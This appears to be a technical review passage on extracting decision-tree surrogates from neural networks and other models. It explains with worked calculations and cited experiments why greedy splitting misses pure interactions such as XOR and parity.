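On four datasets, TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test examples. They were also more accurate than trees fitted directly to the training data. On the heart disease dataset, TREPAN's tree was right in 81.8% of cases, the directly fitted tree in 71.0% and the network in 84.5%.

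None of this helps with a pure interaction. Step 5 scores several features together, but it starts from the single-feature cut in step 4, and for XOR that cut is random. The richer tests also don't always raise fidelity. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) used TREPAN to explain a random forest trained on 134 economic indicators. Fidelity was 74% with single-feature tests, 72% with tests of up to three conditions and 71% with up to five, but these differences are well within the variation between runs.

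Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, queried the network more systematically. Their algorithm first fits a probability distribution to the training inputs, using a mixture of bell-shaped clusters within which the features are independent. To split a leaf, it draws $n$ new inputs from the part of the distribution that falls inside the leaf, labels them with the network and estimates the gain of every single-feature cut. It then splits the leaf with the highest gain and repeats until the tree reaches a set size. Every split gets $n$ new inputs, however deep it is, whereas an older method ran out of data in the deeper leaves because it drew inputs from the whole distribution and discarded those that missed the leaf.

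The extracted trees had higher fidelity than the CART trees in all 12 comparisons, though often only slightly. For a network that classifies breast tumours, the extracted tree's fidelity (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect) was 0.956, compared with 0.949 for CART. For a network that predicts student grades, the extracted tree's mean squared error relative to the network was 4.27, compared with 5.10 for CART.

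### The tree that more queries lead to

Bastani and colleagues also define the exact greedy tree, $T^*$, as the tree that the algorithm would build with infinitely many queries per cut. They prove that, for any tolerance, the extracted tree agrees with $T^*$ on nearly all inputs, with high probability, if the algorithm makes enough queries. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a shorter paper by the same three researchers, explains that this is because the sampling error goes to zero.

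The guarantee is about the distance from the extracted tree to $T^*$. The distance from $T^*$ to the network can be large, and more queries do nothing to shrink it. Take a network that computes

$$f = x_1x_2+0.4x_3+0.3x_4+0.2x_5+0.1x_6$$

on balanced, independent features with values +1 and −1. The variance is 1.30, and the pure interaction $x_1x_2$ accounts for 1.00 of it. With unlimited queries, a greedy tree cuts on $x_3$, then $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_6$, on every path and without any element of chance. After four levels and 16 leaves its $R^2$ is 0.23. A tree of the same depth that cuts on $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ has an $R^2$ of 0.96.

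Bastani and colleagues also measured stability by extracting ten trees from the same diabetes model and calculating the share of corresponding nodes that were identical. This share rose from 0.52 with 2,000 queries to 0.67 with 20,000, while for the older method it stayed near a quarter. This is good evidence that their trees approach $T^*$, but not evidence that $T^*$ resembles the model, since the greedy tree in the example above would be perfectly stable and still miss most of the function.

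The proof assumes that at every node one cut is strictly better than all others, and Bastani and colleagues consider exact ties very unlikely in practice. A pure interaction on its own produces such a tie, because every cut has zero gain. Their algorithm stops when the best gain is zero, so for XOR alone the exact greedy tree is a single leaf. With a finite number of queries, the algorithm cuts on whichever feature happens to look best, which Ray and Page (2005) describe as a random choice that is often wrong.

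### Luck in a shallow tree

How often does a random choice turn out right? Suppose the network computes XOR of two features out of $d$, all two-valued, and ties break at random. Once a path has cut on one of the two relevant features, the greedy search takes the other next. A path of depth $D$ therefore captures the interaction if at least one relevant feature is among its first $D-1$ cuts. The probability is

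$$1-\frac{(d-D+1)(d-D)}{d(d-1)}$$

Paths that succeed explain all the variance among the inputs that follow them, and paths that fail explain none, so the probability is also the tree's expected $R^2$.

| Depth of tree | 10 features | 20 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 19% | 4% |
| 4 | 53% | 28% | 6% |
| 6 | 78% | 45% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 71% | 17% |

The formula does not depend on the number of queries. Unlimited queries allow a deeper tree, but it would be too large for people to read. For the parity of three features, a path has to split on two of them by luck. At depth 4, the chance falls to 18% with ten features and 0.2% with 100.

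Small trees are even less likely to capture the interaction when other features have marginal effects. In the table, the greedy search starts by choosing at random among all the features. In the example with $x_3$ to $x_6$, it spends the first four levels on the four weak effects instead. With ten features in all, the chance of capturing $x_1x_2$ at depth 4 drops from 53% to zero. At depth 6, the fifth-level cut is random among the six remaining features, so the chance is one in three instead of 78%. This is probably the more common case, because a network trained on real data nearly always has some features with marginal effects. The user of the tree would see sensible cuts on features that do matter, and nothing to suggest that the largest term is missing.

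### What noise-free labels add

Noise-free labels from a network help a greedy tree only a little, even though Tan and colleagues' lower bound for nearly pure interactions vanishes without label noise. In the earlier example, $\alpha x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ with a small $\alpha$, a cut on $x_2$ leaves $\alpha x_1$ plus or minus $x_1x_3$. To a method that examines one feature at a time, $x_1x_3$ looks like a coin flip, even though the network computed it exactly. The tree therefore has to detect the small effect of $x_1$ against that apparent noise.

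With 100 irrelevant features and $n$ queries, the one that looks most predictive by chance appears to explain about $8/n$ of the variance. For $\alpha=0.1$, the real effect of $x_1$ in this cell is about 1%, so a few thousand queries are enough to find it. For $\alpha=0.01$, it takes a few hundred thousand. That would be a lot of patients or borrowers, but most networks can label that many queries with a modest amount of computing. Unlimited labels therefore let the tree find nearly pure interactions, provided it is deep enough to reach them after splitting on the stronger marginal effects. Bastani and colleagues used 1,000 queries per cut for their diabetes model, which had 384 features. By the same calculation, some irrelevant feature would often appear to explain 1% of the variance in that model.

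### Changing the distribution of queries

Whether an interaction is pure depends on the distribution of inputs, and the surrogate's maker sets that distribution. Let two independent features each be +1 with probability $p$, so that each has mean $m=2p-1$, and let the network compute their product. At a given value of $x_1$, the product averages $m x_1$. The share of the variance that $x_1$ explains alone is

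$$\frac{m^2(1-m^2)}{1-m^4}=\frac{m^2}{1+m^2}$$

The same calculation works for products of more features.

| Probability of +1 | Product of 2 features | 3 features | 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3.8% | 0.15% | 0.0002% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 8.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 20% | 6.8% |

At 0.8, a thousand queries are more than enough to identify the two features of an XOR among a hundred others, and several thousand are enough for a five-feature parity.

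Page and Ray (2003), in *Skewing*, built a tree-fitting method on this observation. Their motivating example is fruit fly survival, which is an XOR of the fly's sex and the activity of a gene called Sxl. Their datasets were fixed, so they imitated a second distribution by reweighting the examples. For each feature, the method picks a favoured value at random. It multiplies an example's weight by ¾ for each feature that has its favoured value and by ¼ for each that does not. It repeats this with 30 random sets of favoured values and cuts on the feature that shows a clear gain under the most weightings.

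With 30 features in the data, this method learned parities and similar functions of up to six or seven features, using only about 30 times as much computation as an ordinary greedy tree. On small samples it sometimes did worse than the ordinary method. Page and Ray also tried seven standard datasets. Accuracy improved significantly on only one, an artificial problem known to contain an XOR, where it rose from 92.6% to 100%. On the others the gains were 2.8 percentage points or less. Strong pure interactions may be rare in such data, or the datasets may have been too small to reveal them.

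The method's weakness is how it weights examples. An example with ten more favoured values than another weighs $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times as much, so with many features a handful of examples dominate the fit. In a follow-up, *Sequential Skewing*, Ray and Page concede that the original method does not scale to many features and offer a modified version that scales better. Page and Ray remark that in real problems one can rarely request data from a second distribution, but the maker of a surrogate can draw new inputs from the skewed distribution and have the network label them. These inputs all have equal weight, so no handful of examples dominates the fit.

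One skewed distribution is not enough, though, because every distribution has pure interactions of its own. The function $(x_1-0.6)(x_2-0.6)$ is a pure interaction when both features are +1 with probability 0.8, but with balanced features, each feature alone explains 21% of the function's variance. Querying only at 0.8 would therefore reveal XOR but miss this function, while querying only at 0.5 would miss XOR. This is why skewing uses many random weightings.

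This is also why the theory of ID3 uses random shifts. An arbitrary function of $\log n$ features might be pure under a fixed distribution, and a small random shift avoids this with high probability. Brutzkus and Daniely need no random shift for parities of up to $\log n$ out of $n$ features. If every feature's probability stays a fixed distance away from ½, 0 and 1, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially.

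### Where changing the distribution fails

Brutzkus and Daniely conjectured that the result extends from functions of a few features to all functions that a shallow tree can compute. Such a function may involve many features, since a tree can test different ones on each path. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) disproves the conjecture.

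Their counterexample starts from a function that works like computer memory. Ten yes-or-no address features encode a number from 0 to 1,023, which selects one of 1,024 memory features. The output is the value of the selected feature. A tree of depth 11 computes this by reading the ten address features and then the memory feature they select. Each memory feature has a tiny marginal effect because it determines the output in only about one case in a thousand. Blanc and colleagues then replace each address feature with the parity of several new features. This makes the marginal effects of the address features even smaller, as long as the features are independent and no feature takes one value too often. The greedy search therefore starts with the memory features, which are nearly useless until the address is known.

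For an address of length $k$, a tree of depth proportional to $k$ can represent the function, but a greedy tree either reaches depth $2^k$ or still has substantial error. This holds with unlimited data and for all the common impurity measures. The greedy search causes the failure, since a different algorithm works under the same conditions. According to *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, Kalai and Teng had already shown that one can learn depth-$k$ trees under randomly shifted distributions in time polynomial in $2^k$ and the number of features.

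A credit-scoring network is unlikely to compute this function, but a second theorem by Blanc and colleagues is more worrying in practice. It shows that the positive result for functions of a few features does not extend to targets that only come close to such a function. Some targets differ from a function of about $k$ features on an exponentially small share of inputs, yet greedy trees still need exponential depth on them. A trained network is likely to match a simple rule closely but not exactly, so the guarantee for ID3 does not automatically carry over to surrogates.

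### When sampling makes an interaction purer

The choice of inputs can also hide an interaction that real data would reveal. TREPAN draws each feature separately from its own distribution in the training data, so the only correlations in its artificial inputs are those that the tests on the path impose. Suppose a network computes $x_1x_2x_3$, and in the real data $x_2$ and $x_3$ agree 80% of the time. Their product averages 0.6, and a cut on $x_1$ removes 36% of the variance. In TREPAN's artificial inputs, if each feature is balanced, $x_2$ and $x_3$ agree half the time and the cut on $x_1$ removes none of the variance. Bastani and colleagues use a mixture of clusters, which is less likely to hide the interaction because differences between the clusters preserve some of the correlation.

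Trees fitted to artificial inputs can also match the network poorly on real data. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, fitted CART trees to networks using only random inputs. For a network that predicts credit-card default, one such tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the random inputs but only 25.3% of real customers. Its first split separated off customers with a past payment above 373,000, who made up only six in 30,000. Across eight datasets, average agreement on real data was between 60% and 73%, depending on how the random inputs were drawn.

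Queries chosen to expose an interaction can thus be less like real cases. A surrogate's maker could use skewed queries only to choose which features to split on, then use realistic inputs to set the leaf predictions and measure fidelity. The skewed queries must still be inputs for which the network's behaviour matters, because an interaction that appears only on impossible inputs doesn't help the reader of the tree.

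### Changing one feature at a time

So far the queries have fed the same greedy criterion, which averages the network's outputs over all the other features. For XOR, this averaging hides the effect of $x_1$. Flipping $x_1$ in a single input while holding the other features fixed always changes XOR's output.

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) uses a known result on learning from queries. If a network depends on only $k$ of $d$ binary features, one can recover those features and the complete table of outputs with on the order of $k\log d+2^k\log(1/\delta)$ queries, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure.

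A binary search can find the interacting features. It starts with two random inputs on which the network's outputs differ; for XOR, half of all pairs qualify. A third input copies about half of the disagreeing features from one and the rest from the other. Its output differs from that of one of the two originals. The search keeps that pair, which disagrees on about half as many features, and repeats. With 1,000 features, about ten queries narrow the difference down to a single feature, which must be relevant. The search then holds that feature fixed and looks for the next one. For XOR, this takes a few dozen queries, and the table of outputs for the two features converts directly into a tree with two levels. A path of depth 4 in a greedy tree would have only a 0.6% chance of capturing the interaction, however many queries its maker ran.

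The method assumes that the network completely ignores all other features. If the network responds slightly to every feature, the search will keep identifying more features as relevant, so in practice someone has to decide how large a change in the output makes a feature relevant.

Queries can also improve the splitting criterion while the search stays greedy. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan) scores a feature by how much more stable the output is under random changes to the inputs when that feature is held fixed. Suppose each feature gets a fresh random value with probability 0.1. The output of XOR then changes 9.5% of the time. With $x_1$ held fixed it changes 5% of the time, so $x_1$ scores 4.5 percentage points, and so does $x_2$. Irrelevant features score zero. A tree that splits on the highest-scoring feature therefore captures XOR in its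 first two levels.

The general guarantee is much weaker than this example. It covers binary features and uniform inputs, and the tree depth it allows grows with the cube of $D/\varepsilon$, where $D$ is the depth of the smallest adequate tree and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. For $D=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 8,000 levels before constant factors. Blanc and colleagues therefore never build the whole tree. They compute only the path a given input would follow and present the features on that path as an explanation of that output.

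### Using the network's internal activations

When a function depends on many features through a small tree, queries alone may not be enough to find that tree. Finding the smallest tree from queries is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Boix-Adserà avoids this problem by examining the network's activations, the numbers its internal units compute.

The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis. In a tree, this means that for each partial path, such as "$x_3$ is true and $x_7$ is false", some weighted sum of activations equals 1 when the path's conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The first phase of extraction starts with single conditions, fits a small linear model (a probe) to test whether the activations encode each one, discards those that fail and extends the rest by one more condition. The second phase estimates how well each surviving path predicts the network's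 output and uses dynamic programming to assemble the best tree from these paths. Neither phase requires a single cut to have a gain, so the method does not put pure interactions at a disadvantage.

If the hypothesis holds, extraction takes time polynomial in the size of the tree and the number of features when inputs are uniform. Boix-Adserà tested the method on networks trained on random trees of depth 2 to 5 with 100 features, using five trees for each depth. When the search kept the best 200 candidates at each level, the extracted tree matched the original on every input for all 15 trees of depth 2 to 4. At depth 5, with 1,000 candidates, four of five matched and the other agreed on 97% of inputs. The depth-5 search took about 540,000 probes, or 0.02% of what an exhaustive search would need. But random trees usually give most of their features some marginal effect, so these tests do not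 show how the method handles pure interactions.

XOR may violate the hypothesis. A network can compute it with two hidden units that output $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ and $\max(0, -x_1-x_2)$. Both units output zero whenever the two features differ, so the activations are identical for $(+1,-1)$ and $(-1,+1)$, and no probe can recover $x_1$ from them. The theoretical version of the search would discard $x_1$ at the first step. The version in the experiments keeps a fixed number of candidates regardless of their scores, so with 100 features and 200 candidates it would keep every single-feature condition and go on to test all pairs.

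Boix-Adserà also separates the amount of data needed from the amount of computing. If some tree in the permitted class matches the network to any desired accuracy, the number of sample inputs needed for error $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ is on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$, however complicated the class. For 1% error and 95% confidence, that is about 300, up to a constant. This is enough because the network's function is already known, and the samples are needed only to learn which inputs are common. The theorem does not supply a fast algorithm, and it does not apply when no permitted tree matches the network, which is usually the case for trees small enough to read. Finding the best imperfect match can take many more samples, and for some classes of models no finite number is enough.

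## Experiments with interactions planted in advance

The proofs about greedy splits rely on idealised features and very large samples, so they give only a rough idea of how much a greedy tree misses on a dataset of ordinary size. To measure this, researchers write down a function that contains an interaction, generate data from it and check how much of the function a tree recovers. Most of these experiments use noisy data and random forests. Averaging many trees usually lowers the error, so a single surrogate tree would probably do no better than the forests.

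### Random forests and a pure interaction

Blum and colleagues planted five functions. For each one they drew 500 samples, added standard normal noise to the outputs and tuned every method by cross-validation, which tries out settings on held-out parts of the data. They then measured the mean squared distance between the predictions and the noise-free function on 500 fresh inputs, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The function with the strongest pure interaction was

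$$10\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)+\sum_{k=3}^{6}x_k$$

with six independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Method | Mean squared error | Equivalent $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the average | 1.027 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.510 | 0.50 |
| Extremely randomized trees | 0.418 | 0.59 |
| Random Split Random Forest | 0.190 | 0.81 |
| Interaction Forest | 0.154 | 0.85 |

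The interaction contributes 0.69 to the variance of this function, and the four single-feature terms contribute 0.33. A forest that learned the four terms perfectly and nothing of the interaction would have an error of 0.69. The random forest had a lower error, so it must have learned at least a quarter of the interaction. With only six features, cuts land on $x_1$ or $x_2$ by chance fairly often.

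More data helped surprisingly little. Even with a million samples, a random forest had a larger error than either of the last two methods in the table had with 5,000.

Random forests can restrict each split to a random subset of the features. If the subset contains a single feature, some cuts have to fall on $x_1$ and $x_2$. The restriction did not help for this function, and at every sample size the best forests chose freely among all six features. But for a pure interaction of three features, $24(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)(x_3-0.5)$ plus three single-feature terms, Blum and colleagues found that one random feature per split was clearly best, and that free choice began to catch up only in very large samples.

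Extremely randomized trees also draw the thresholds at random, then keep the best of the resulting cuts. On the function in the table, their best setting picked the feature completely at random and chose among only five random thresholds. This setting beat the ordinary forest, but its error was still more than twice that of the two methods that change the shape of the split.

Experiments with class labels support the same conclusion. In *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023), random forests outperformed the other methods on four planted datasets but did comparatively worse on XOR, although a tree with three cuts would separate the classes perfectly. The paper attributes the weaker result on XOR to how forests build their trees.

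*MotherTree* (2026), which presents a tree-building method trained on synthetic data, makes the task harder by adding distractors, features that each weakly predict the label on their own. Its trees have at most five levels, and a parity of five features needs all five. A path that tests a distractor can therefore test at most four of the parity's features, which explains none of the parity. Without distractors, the task is easy for CART because a five-level tree on five features ends up testing all of them, whatever the order.

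### How the two modified forests split

For each pair of features it considers, an Interaction Forest draws random thresholds and builds seven ways to divide the cell in two. Two are ordinary cuts on a single feature. Four separate one corner from the rest of the cell, for example the inputs where both features are low. The seventh puts two opposite corners on one side and the remaining two on the other, which is the XOR pattern. The forest then keeps the division with the largest impurity decrease.

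For $(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$ with both thresholds at 0.5, the XOR-shaped division removes 56% of the variance in a single step. Separating one corner removes 19%, and an ordinary cut removes none. Random thresholds rarely fall exactly in the middle, but the forest makes many attempts. With the best setting for the function in the table, it drew 99 pairs per cell, although six features form only 15 different pairs.

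A Random Split Random Forest keeps ordinary cuts but judges them two levels at a time:

1. Cut the cell on a random feature at a random threshold.
2. Apply CART to each of the two halves, which gives four cells.
3. Go back to the original cell and repeat this with other random first cuts.
4. Keep the four cells with the largest total impurity decrease.

The first cut no longer has to produce a gain by itself. Suppose it splits $x_1$ at threshold $s$, and CART then cuts both sides at $x_2=0.5$. Together, the cuts remove a share of $2.25\,s(1-s)$ of the interaction's variance, which is 56% for $s=0.5$, 20% for $s=0.1$ and 37.5% on average over all thresholds. The share is close to zero when $s$ is near the edges of the range, so random thresholds also help by avoiding CART's tendency to cut there (its end-cut preference).

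In one variant of the method, just three candidates per step were enough to bring the error down to about 0.25, half that of the ordinary forest. Two levels are not enough for a pure interaction of three features, but Blum and colleagues describe an extension for interactions of up to $D$ features, which makes $D-1$ levels of random cuts before applying CART.

### Correlated features and hierarchical interactions

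Two of the other planted functions make a useful comparison, because they contain the same interaction terms. The first is

$$-2\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+2\sin(\pi x_2x_3)$$

with features that have a correlation of 0.3. The correlation gives individual features slight effects, so the interactions are only nearly pure. The second, hierarchical function adds an effect for each of the three features: $-2\sin(\pi x_1)+2\sin(\pi x_2)-2\sin(\pi x_3)$. Both use the same correlated features, and Blum and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant ones.

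| Function | Features in all | Predicting the average | Random forest | Random Split Random Forest | Interaction Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly pure | 4 | 2.137 | 0.311 | 0.208 | 0.170 |
| Nearly pure | 10 | 2.170 | 0.697 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| Nearly pure | 30 | 2.163 | 1.338 | 0.389 | 0.325 |
| Hierarchical | 4 | 8.070 | 0.418 | 0.425 | 0.394 |
| Hierarchical | 10 | 8.116 | 0.555 | 0.552 | 0.515 |
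| Hierarchical | 30 | 8.062 | 0.677 | 0.682 | 0.623 |

On the nearly pure function, irrelevant features reduced the random forest's accuracy much more than the Interaction Forest's. As the number of features rose from four to 30, the random forest's $R^2$ fell from 0.85 to 0.38, while the Interaction Forest's fell from 0.92 to 0.85. A moderate correlation between features therefore does not keep a greedy search from performing poorly when many features are irrelevant.

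The gap nearly closes on the hierarchical function. With 30 features, the random forest's error was half what it had been on the nearly pure function, although the interactions were the same and the whole function varied almost four times as much. The added single-feature effects led CART to split on the right features, and splits further down the tree could then pick up the interactions. This is probably the clearest experimental evidence that CART has trouble with missing marginal effects and not with interactions in general.

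A model may miss a weaker pure interaction and still score well overall. In $5(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)+5x_3$, the interaction has a variance of 0.174, about 8% of the total. With ten features, the random forest had an error of 0.235 and an $R^2$ of 0.90. A model that ignored the interaction but got $x_3$ right would have had a smaller error. With 30 features, even the two modified forests had errors above 0.2, so they may have missed the interaction too.

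### Genetic simulations

Geneticists worry about the same problem because some gene variants may matter only in combination. One variant of the gene MDR1, for example, had very little effect of its own on the risk of Parkinson's disease but interacted significantly with pesticide exposure. Wright, Ziegler and König (2016), in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, distinguish between capturing an interaction and detecting it. A forest captures an interaction if it ranks the variants involved as important, and detects it if it also shows that they act together.

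Wright and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 100 genetic variants each. Two variants interacted, five had only effects of their own and 93 were noise. When effects were moderate, the random forests' impurity-based importance scores ranked both interacting variants among the top seven in almost every run, even in the model called "interaction only". Wright and colleagues conclude that random forests generally capture interactions.

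That is the model in which Lengerich and colleagues found sizeable single-variant effects. In the published risk table, disease risk is 35% for people who lack the rarer form of either variant and rises to 72% for those with two copies of both. When the rarer form has a frequency of 40%, people with zero, one or two copies of the first variant have average risks of 35%, 42% and 50%. Any greedy tree can use a difference of that size, so the result is weak evidence about pure interactions.

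The detection findings are more relevant to surrogate trees. One of the three scores that Wright and colleagues tested rates a pair of features by how soon a split on one appears below a split on the other. Hall and H2O.ai give a similar rule for reading interactions off a surrogate. With moderate effects, all three scores picked out the two variants more often when the variants had separate effects and no interaction than when they had only the interaction. Features with strong individual effects end up close together in a tree whether or not they interact.

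Winham, Colby and colleagues (2012) ran a stricter test in *SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic data*. They compared three disease models in which two interacting variants together explained about 1% of the variation in disease. In the first model both variants also had effects of their own, in the second only one did, and in the third neither did. The researchers counted a variant as detected if it ranked in the top two.

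When both variants had effects of their own, the forests usually found them, though less often as the number of variants grew. When neither did, the forests almost never found them with more than ten variants, and they classified patients about as well as chance. The total signal was the same in both models, so a weaker signal cannot explain the difference. The result agrees with the lower bound that Tan and colleagues prove for greedy trees and their ensembles.

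The second model is closer to the example $x_2+x_1x_2$, in which CART can reach $x_1$ after it has cut on $x_2$. The forests found the variant with its own effect but mostly missed its partner when there were many variants. They could in principle find the partner, but with effects this small, a sample of a thousand people probably leaves too little signal in each cell. In a related set of simulations with more than ten variants, the forests rarely did better than testing each variant separately.

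### Surrogates with equations in their leaves

The experiments so far fit trees directly to data. In a surrogate experiment, researchers train a model on data generated from a planted function, then fit the tree to the model's outputs. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) follows this design with a boosted tree ensemble as the model. Herbinger and colleagues used the same design for a larger comparison of four algorithms, SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree, which put a linear equation in each leaf where CART puts a constant. The equations are meant to capture single-feature effects so that the splits can capture interactions.

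The four algorithms choose their cuts differently:

- SLIM works like CART. It tries every cut, fits an equation on each side and keeps the cut with the smallest squared error.
- MOB and CTree fit one equation to the whole cell and test whether its coefficients change along each feature. They cut on the feature with the strongest evidence of a change.
- GUIDE tests whether the equation's errors tend to be positive or negative for certain values of a feature, or for certain combinations of two features.

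Herbinger and colleagues generated data from three known functions, trained the models on 1,000 samples, tested them on 500 more and repeated this 100 times. The simplest function was $x_1+4x_2+3x_2x_3$, with features between −1 and 1. SLIM's surrogate of a linear model had an average test $R^2$ of 0.963 with two leaves and 0.999 with about 16.

In the second function, $x_2$ has a different slope in each of four groups of inputs defined by $x_3$ and $x_1$. SLIM and GUIDE split on $x_3$ and $x_1$ and needed only a few leaves. MOB and CTree tended to split on $x_2$, so they needed many more leaves and still had lower fidelity.

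*Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models* (Loibl, 2023), the master's thesis behind this comparison, examined the first cut more closely. Loibl planted two equally strong interactions, each between a feature with a linear effect and a feature that switches that effect on or off. SLIM and GUIDE more often cut on a switch, which is better because one cut then describes the interaction exactly. CTree more often cut on a feature with a linear effect, and MOB's first cut depended on the type of features. The number of values also mattered. When one switch had two values and the other had six categories, GUIDE always cut on the one with two values. Readers of the surrogate should therefore not assume that the feature at the top has the strongest interaction.

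These experiments don't test whether surrogates of neural networks miss pure interactions. Herbinger and colleagues explained linear or additive models with the correct interaction terms, and boosted ensembles built with XGBoost, but no neural networks. Every planted interaction also involved $x_2$, which had a strong effect of its own in all three functions, so none of the functions contained a pure interaction.

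### What linear leaves can and cannot reveal

Let $y=x_1x_2$, a pure interaction, with both features independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The variance of $y$ is 1/9. If each leaf predicts a constant, a cut on $x_1$ removes none of this variance, because $y$ averages to zero on both sides.

If each leaf holds a linear equation, a cut at $x_1=0$ removes 75% of the variance. On the right side $x_1$ averages ½, so the best equation is $y=\tfrac12x_2$. Its error is $(x_1-\tfrac12)x_2$, which has a variance of 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36, a quarter of the original variance of 1/9. On the left side the best equation is $y=-\tfrac12x_2$, and the error variance is the same.

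A cut at threshold $s$ removes a fraction $\tfrac34(1-s^2)$ of the variance, so the gain is largest in the middle of the range. The search can therefore use the gain to choose the threshold as well as the feature. Dividing $x_1$ into $k$ equal slices leaves $1/k^2$ of the variance.

Herbinger and colleagues' results closely match this calculation. In $x_1+4x_2+3x_2x_3$, the interaction makes up 15% of the variance, and the leaf equations fit the rest. Two leaves should give an $R^2$ of 1 − 0.15/4 = 0.9625, and the reported value is 0.963. Sixteen leaves should give 1 − 0.15/256 = 0.9994, and SLIM's trees of nearly that size reach 0.9993.

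The other three algorithms should also respond to $x_1x_2$. MOB and CTree in effect multiply the equation's error by $x_2$, giving $x_1x_2^2$, which rises steadily with $x_1$. GUIDE finds nothing when it tests either feature alone, but its test for pairs detects the pattern. For CTree, this is an improvement over the conditional inference trees with constant leaves that the iml package builds.

The difference can be large. In the earlier example, where the network computes $x_1x_2+0.4x_3+0.3x_4+0.2x_5+0.1x_6$ on two-valued features, CART had an $R^2$ of 0.23 after four levels and 16 leaves. With linear leaves, a single cut on $x_1$ reproduces the network exactly. But this tree never cuts on $x_2$, so no path contains both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the interaction appears only as a coefficient of $x_2$ that is +1 in one leaf and −1 in the other.

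Linear leaves do not help with a parity of three features. After a cut on $x_1$, the function $x_1x_2x_3$ becomes $x_2x_3$ on one side and $-x_2x_3$ on the other. The best linear fit to either is zero, so the cut does not reduce the error. In general, for two-valued features, a cut with constant leaves reveals a pure interaction only if earlier cuts on the path have fixed every other feature in it. With linear leaves, one other feature may still be free, because the linear equation can fit its effect. Linear leaves therefore reveal pure interactions of two features, but larger ones only after other cuts have fixed all but two of the features.

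### Function trees

*Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) proposes a different kind of tree as a surrogate. Each node holds a function of one feature. Multiplying the functions along the path from the root to a node gives one term, and the model's prediction is the sum of the terms for all nodes. A path through $x_1$ and $x_2$ thus represents an interaction between them directly, instead of approximating it in steps with repeated splits.

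The construction is still greedy. At each step the algorithm tries adding a node below every existing node, using the best curve for each feature, and keeps the addition that reduces the squared error most. It then re-estimates all the earlier curves. The first node below the root can only be a curve in one feature, so it can capture only that feature's marginal effect. For a pure interaction that effect is zero, however flexible the curve.

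Friedman's first planted function does not test whether tree surrogates miss pure interactions. It is the sum of four terms in eight normally distributed features with mean zero. One term, $7x_3^2$, is a curve in a single feature. Two are interactions of two features, $4\sin(\pi x_1)\cos(\pi x_2)$ and $5\sin(\pi(x_7+0.1)x_8)$. The last is an interaction of three features, $15(x_4+0.4)(x_5-0.6)(x_6+0.2)$.

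A function tree with nine nodes, fitted to 10,000 noisy samples, recovered 97% of the variance, including the three-way interaction. The small constants in these terms matter for this result because they give the greedy search marginal effects to start from, although the marginal effect of $x_8$ is weak. Without 0.4, −0.6 and 0.2, the three-way term would be $15x_4x_5x_6$, in which no feature has an effect unless the other two are fixed. Without 0.1, the term in $x_7$ and $x_8$ would be $5\sin(\pi x_7x_8)$, a pure interaction of two features.

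Friedman also tried function trees as surrogates. The planted function used ten features, with interactions among up to three of them, and another 20 features were irrelevant. The surrogate reached an $R^2$ of about 0.98 for an XGBoost model, above 0.99 for a random forest, and 0.96 for an XGBoost model trained on class labels. The surrogate of the first XGBoost model showed essentially the planted effects. The surrogate of the forest showed several three-way interactions that the planted function does not contain. These were probably in the forest, given the surrogate's high fidelity. But again every interacting feature had an effect of its own, and none of the models was a neural network.

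### A greedy tree fitted to a parity network

In *DeepRED*, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016) ran a direct test on a neural network. They built a network by hand that computes the parity of eight binary features. They set aside 106 of the 256 possible inputs for testing and used the network to label up to 150 of the others. Then they fitted a tree to those labels with C4.5, a greedy classification algorithm that also splits on one feature at a time. Across three stopping rules and four sample sizes, the tree never agreed with the network on more than 50% of the test inputs.

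Zilke and colleagues' own method, DeepRED, reached 100% fidelity with the same 150 inputs. With only 75 inputs, its fidelity was still above 90%, according to their slides. DeepRED also uses C4.5, but it works backwards through the network one layer at a time. It first fits a tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer, then trees that predict the conditions in that tree from the layer before, and so on back to the inputs. It then merges these trees into one set of rules.

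Greedy splits probably succeed here because the hidden layers divide the parity into steps, so no single tree has to fit a pure interaction. A standard way to compute XOR uses one hidden unit that is active when at least one input is on and another that is active when both are. Each input has an effect of its own on both units, and each unit has an effect of its own on the result. The network's hidden layers, with 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 units, are consistent with a design that combines the inputs in pairs and then combines the results.

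The test shows that a greedy surrogate can fail completely on a network that computes a pure interaction, but it does not establish that the greedy search caused the failure. A parity of eight features depends on all of them, so a tree that represents it needs 256 leaves. Changing any one feature flips the output, so no tree can predict the output for a new input from similar ones. An optimal tree fitted to the same 150 inputs would very likely have failed too. DeepRED's perfect rules contained 1,024 conditions, so they were no easier to read.

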